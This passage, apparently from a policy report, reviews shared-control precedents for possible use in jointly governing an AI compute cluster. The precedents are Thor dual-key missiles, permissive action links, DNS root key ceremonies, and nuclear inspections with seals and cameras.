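Urenco and EuroHPC control their machines through votes and contracts. In a few other cases, governments and engineers have built shared control into physical locks, so that one party can't act until another turns a key or supplies a code. The best-known examples protect nuclear weapons and the internet's address system.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

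In February 1958 the United States agreed to supply Britain with Thor, a nuclear missile that could reach the Soviet Union from British bases but not from American ones. Britain eventually had 60 of them. Under the agreement, published in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain owned and operated the missiles, the United States kept full custody of the warheads, and launching them was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments".

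Launching a Thor missile from Britain required two keys. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*). The crew at each site was British except for one American, called the Authentication Officer. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the countdown could not proceed to a launch until he had turned his key. The British crew would receive a coded order from the prime minister through the Royal Air Force, and the American would receive a separate one from the president through the US Air Force, so neither had to rely on the other to learn what their own government had decided.

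Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament that the Americans would have "negative control", meaning they could prevent a launch but not order one. The keys did not determine how the two leaders would reach a decision, but a separate understanding from June 1958 set out how they would consult each other first. The historical study *A matter of joint decision* examines that understanding.

The British veto appears to have been stronger than the American one. Twigge and Scott think British crews might have found a way to arm the missiles without the American, but consider it virtually inconceivable that one American could have launched a missile without the British. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force quickly began fixing the fault. Another launch officer recalled that inventing ways round the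 dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them.

A foreign engineer with a key inside a host state's data centre would be in the same position as the American officer, because the host could outnumber the foreign staff there. It would be safer for each member to sign chip licences in its own country.

The Americans also gave up some of their control to make the missiles quicker to prepare. The original plan was to store the warheads separately, which would have been a much stronger safeguard than a key. But preparing a missile would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, depending on where the warheads were, compared with 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the warheads were fitted to the missiles, despite a warning to the US secretary of state that American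 custody would then amount to little more than holding one of the keys.

Members of an AI cluster would face similar pressure to take shortcuts whenever their safeguards slowed the work. Each shortcut may be sensible, but together they could leave the members with a veto that has little practical effect.

The Thor missile is a precedent only for requiring joint permission to start. The crew could pause the countdown eight minutes before launch, or two minutes before if they had fuelled the missile, but neither government could recall it after launch. The owners of a 90-day training run have far more time to change their minds, and Thor's designers never had to decide what should happen if one owner did.

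### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL), which Thor never had, is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. According to a history hosted by Columbia University, PALs grew out of American worries about weapons stationed with allies. Inspectors visiting a German airfield found a plane loaded with nuclear weapons, a German pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. When they asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and one of the inspectors told him to shoot the bomb instead.

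With a lock on the bomb, the pilot could still take off, but the weapon would not work until the Americans released the code. The ally also had a veto, because it owned the plane and could keep its pilot on the ground, but the lock itself enforced only American consent.

Most of these locks protect American weapons from thieves and from American officers acting without orders, and involve no second state. Some early versions let two people each hold half the code, but both answered to the same president. A chip licence that only one government could sign would also leave control with a single state.

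American commanders resisted the locks for years. They eventually accepted the locks because locked weapons are safer to move, so they could spread their weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. This is an encouraging precedent for chip licences, which might similarly make a cautious government willing to let some of a project's chips be kept abroad.

The locks were often less effective in practice than in theory. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller American nuclear weapons still had no PALs. At missile silos in the United States, the code was eight zeros. Most of the navy's weapons had no PALs either, partly because submarines are hard to reach by radio. Crews relied instead on several keys and on procedures involving most of the people on board.

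A lock also stops giving its owner control once somebody in the field has the code, and a long chip licence has the same effect. According to a declassified American memo in the National Security Archive, officials could, if necessary, give the combination to the American custodian with the unit, which would return the weapon to the level of control it had before the locks.

The nearest thing to a stop right in this history is an order from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had stationed Jupiter missiles without PALs in Turkey. On President Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. The order would have worked only if American troops could reach the missiles in time, and the Turkish forces who controlled the missiles might have objected.

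### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that computers use to find websites. Digital signatures let computers detect forged entries. Each signature depends on a key that another key has signed, and the chain begins with a single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the American non-profit ICANN, manages the root key.

About four times a year, PTI holds a ceremony at one of two secure sites, in California and Virginia. The root key signs the working keys that the company Verisign will use to sign the top level of the directory over the next quarter. According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using the equipment takes at least seven people:

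1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room.
2. Two safe controllers, from two separate groups, give access to the equipment and to the credentials that activate it.
3. At least three of seven "crypto officers" open deposit boxes with their own metal keys and take out their credentials.
4. They use these to activate the device that holds the root key.

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the seven officers to come from separate organisations, none of them connected to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The same public document gives the PIN for every smart card, 11223344. The PIN doesn't need to be secret because the security comes from having the right people present.

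PTI chose these numbers so that if 5% of the people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude would be less than one in a million. The binomial formula gives a chance of about 0.4% that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest. The conspirators would also need one dishonest person from each of two pairs of safe controllers, which reduces the chance to about one in 28,000. They would still need an administrator and a witness.

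The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to cheat, but officers appointed by governments wouldn't. Under a three-of-seven rule, if three officers took orders from the same state, that state could supply all the officers needed for a ceremony.

A different group of seven people protects the backups. Each holds a smart card with one share of the key that decrypts the backups, and any five can rebuild that key through secret sharing. Every year they must prove that they still have their cards. The encrypted backups stay at PTI's sites, so recovering the root key from the backups requires both the staff and five of the cardholders.

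An AI cluster could likewise set a lower threshold for renewing a daily licence than for moving the model's weights to a new site.

PTI films everyone who enters the secure areas. The ceremonies follow a detailed script, and PTI streams them live and publishes the recordings, software and other materials. Kim Davies, then PTI's president, says in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) that the main aim is to prevent undetected access. If PTI discovered a break-in, it could replace the root key.

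Replacing the key is a lot of work, because computers around the world have to be updated to trust the new one. PTI made its latest replacement available on the root servers in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS, which runs Japan's national domain, the change went as planned, although there were reports of problems on some systems (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026).

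This remedy would be only partly available to an AI cluster. The members could replace a stolen signing key if the chips accepted updates, but replacing a stolen model would not stop the thief from using it. Detection is therefore a much weaker defence for weights than for the root key, and the members would have to spend more on preventing theft.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

Each of the root key's signatures is valid for at most 21 days, and PTI normally can't issue any that expire more than 180 days ahead. If the officers stopped attending the ceremonies, the signatures would eventually run out, and computers that check them would start rejecting genuine answers. The ceremonies are therefore a working example of a continuous process that depends on expiring permission.

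On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in California were replacing a lock on one of the safes. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, which set off some of the lock's defences against burglars. The officers had flown in from around the world, and Davies worried that they would have to leave before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late. According to *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020), it was the first that PTI had ever had to reschedule.

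Internet users noticed nothing. The ceremony was meant to produce signatures for April to June, so PTI still had about seven weeks before it needed them, and it had a complete replica site in Virginia. A cluster that needed a new licence every day would have had to stop, but seven weeks of slack would let a host do more than half of a 90-day training run without its partners' approval.

The pandemic was a harder test, because the officers couldn't travel to the next ceremony in April. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if the ceremony could not take place (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). Davies observed that spreading the officers around the world protects against collusion but becomes "your worst enemy" in such an emergency.

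PTI revised its rules and asked officers to give up their credentials. Four of the seven sent them to stand-ins in Los Angeles who all worked for PTI or ICANN. The officers watched by video and could interrupt. The staff then signed nine months of material instead of three and kept the later signatures in reserve.

Myasoedov (2020) had warned on a mailing list that using the credentials without their owners in the room would "shatter confidence" in the system. The alternative, as Damas described it, was for staff, and possibly a locksmith, to force open the deposit boxes while everyone else watched online. Staff had already drilled out the boxes of two officers who had resigned.

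The episode ended well, but it shows that the officers' control depended on PTI's cooperation. PTI had the building, the safes and a disaster procedure for working without the usual number of officers. It used them openly and with the community's support. A host state could use a similar procedure to shut out its partners, and could create the emergency itself. Both of PTI's sites are in the United States, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* tells officers to keep a US entry visa if they need one. A government that wanted to keep foreign key-holders away from a cluster could refuse them visas.

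Davies acknowledged that PTI had not properly defined when its disaster procedure should apply. In *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (2020), Davies also asked whether PTI should have sites in other countries, or share control electronically instead of flying people to a safe. More sites would make it easier to reach one in a crisis, but would cost more and give attackers more targets. Members of an AI cluster would have a stronger reason to sign remotely, because they would need new licences every few days.

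### Inspectors, seals and cameras

Rival states have a longer record with observation. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had both built uranium enrichment plants outside international inspection, created a joint agency called ABACC to check each other's nuclear material. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites and compare the operators' records with what they can count, weigh and measure. Harack and colleagues point out that some agreements require each state to prove its own compliance while checking the other's. ABACC is a clear example, and under it neither country can demand a kind of access that it would refuse to give.

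The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, also checks both countries. A third party is useful because two neighbours might decide to overlook each other's breaches. It can also cause friction, as in 2004, when Brazil argued with the IAEA over the screens it used to keep the centrifuges at its Resende plant secret. They agreed that the centrifuges would stay largely covered but that inspectors could examine the equipment around them. An AI company would likewise want members to check its workloads without seeing its methods.

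The IAEA relies on seals and cameras between visits. A typical metal seal closes a wire loop around a container or a door and has unique marks inside. Inspectors later remove the seal and compare the marks with earlier records to see whether anyone has opened or replaced it. Cameras in tamper-resistant housings record activity in places such as fuel stores. PTI applies the same principle by keeping its equipment in numbered, tamper-evident bags.

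Seals can't prevent a determined government from reopening a facility. In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. Other governments knew at once that something was wrong, but the IAEA had no means of stopping the reactor or the plant that extracted plutonium. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Seals on an AI cluster's server cabinets, network recorders and cable ducts could show that someone had opened a cabinet or moved a chip, but they would miss a model being copied out through an approved cable. Cameras have the same limitation, since a forbidden training run looks the same as a permitted one. Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods from one visit to the next, but a cluster's software can change completely without anyone moving the equipment.

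### Which precedents fit an AI cluster

| Arrangement | What one party can do alone | How somebody might get round it | Closest power in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor keys | Prevent a launch | The crew on site bypasses the other key | Start permission |
| PALs on weapons with allies | The US can withhold the code; the ally can refuse to fly | Somebody releases the code early | Start permission, with the lock serving one state |
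| Root key ceremonies | One officer can do little; five of seven can prevent a normal ceremony | Staff use stand-ins or force the boxes | Expiring permission |
| ABACC | Inspect the other country's declared sites | Hide material elsewhere | Observation |
| IAEA seals and cameras | The agency can detect and report tampering | The host expels the inspectors | Observation |

Start permission has the best precedents, partly because refusing it usually does little harm. A missile that stays on its launch pad causes no damage, so both governments could accept a rule that launching it required their agreement. Similarly, members may be annoyed if a partner refuses to approve a new training run, but they haven't yet spent the money or come to depend on the result.

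A halt is different because other people rely on the work. When the root key officers couldn't travel, nobody at PTI considered it acceptable to let the signatures run out. Staff looked for a way to do without the officers, and one of the last resorts Davies listed was removing the signatures from the root. The members of a cluster would feel the same pressure if a halt cost them $73 million a day or switched off a hospital's software, and they might start to treat the partner who called it as a problem to work around.

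None of these arrangements gives one party both a recognised right and a reliable means to stop a continuous process that others depend on. Intelsat, Urenco, Eurodif and EuroHPC also gave no such right to a partner that did not host or run the equipment. Neighbouring countries that share a power line come closer, since each can disconnect it at its own end. But each has this ability because part of the line is on its own territory, and disconnecting the line stops only the exchange of electricity between them, not the other country's power stations. A member that hosts a third of a distributed cluster has much the same control over its own chips.

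A separate right to stop the cluster for members without machines at home would therefore be new, and it might not work the first time they needed it. According to the Harrington Museum, the Thor crews fired 12 missiles from California as training launches, and one failed. A cluster could practise halting in the same way, with a different member calling the halt each time and the host's staff forbidden to help. At $73 million a day, a ten-minute stop would cost about $500,000, plus the cost of the time needed to restart.
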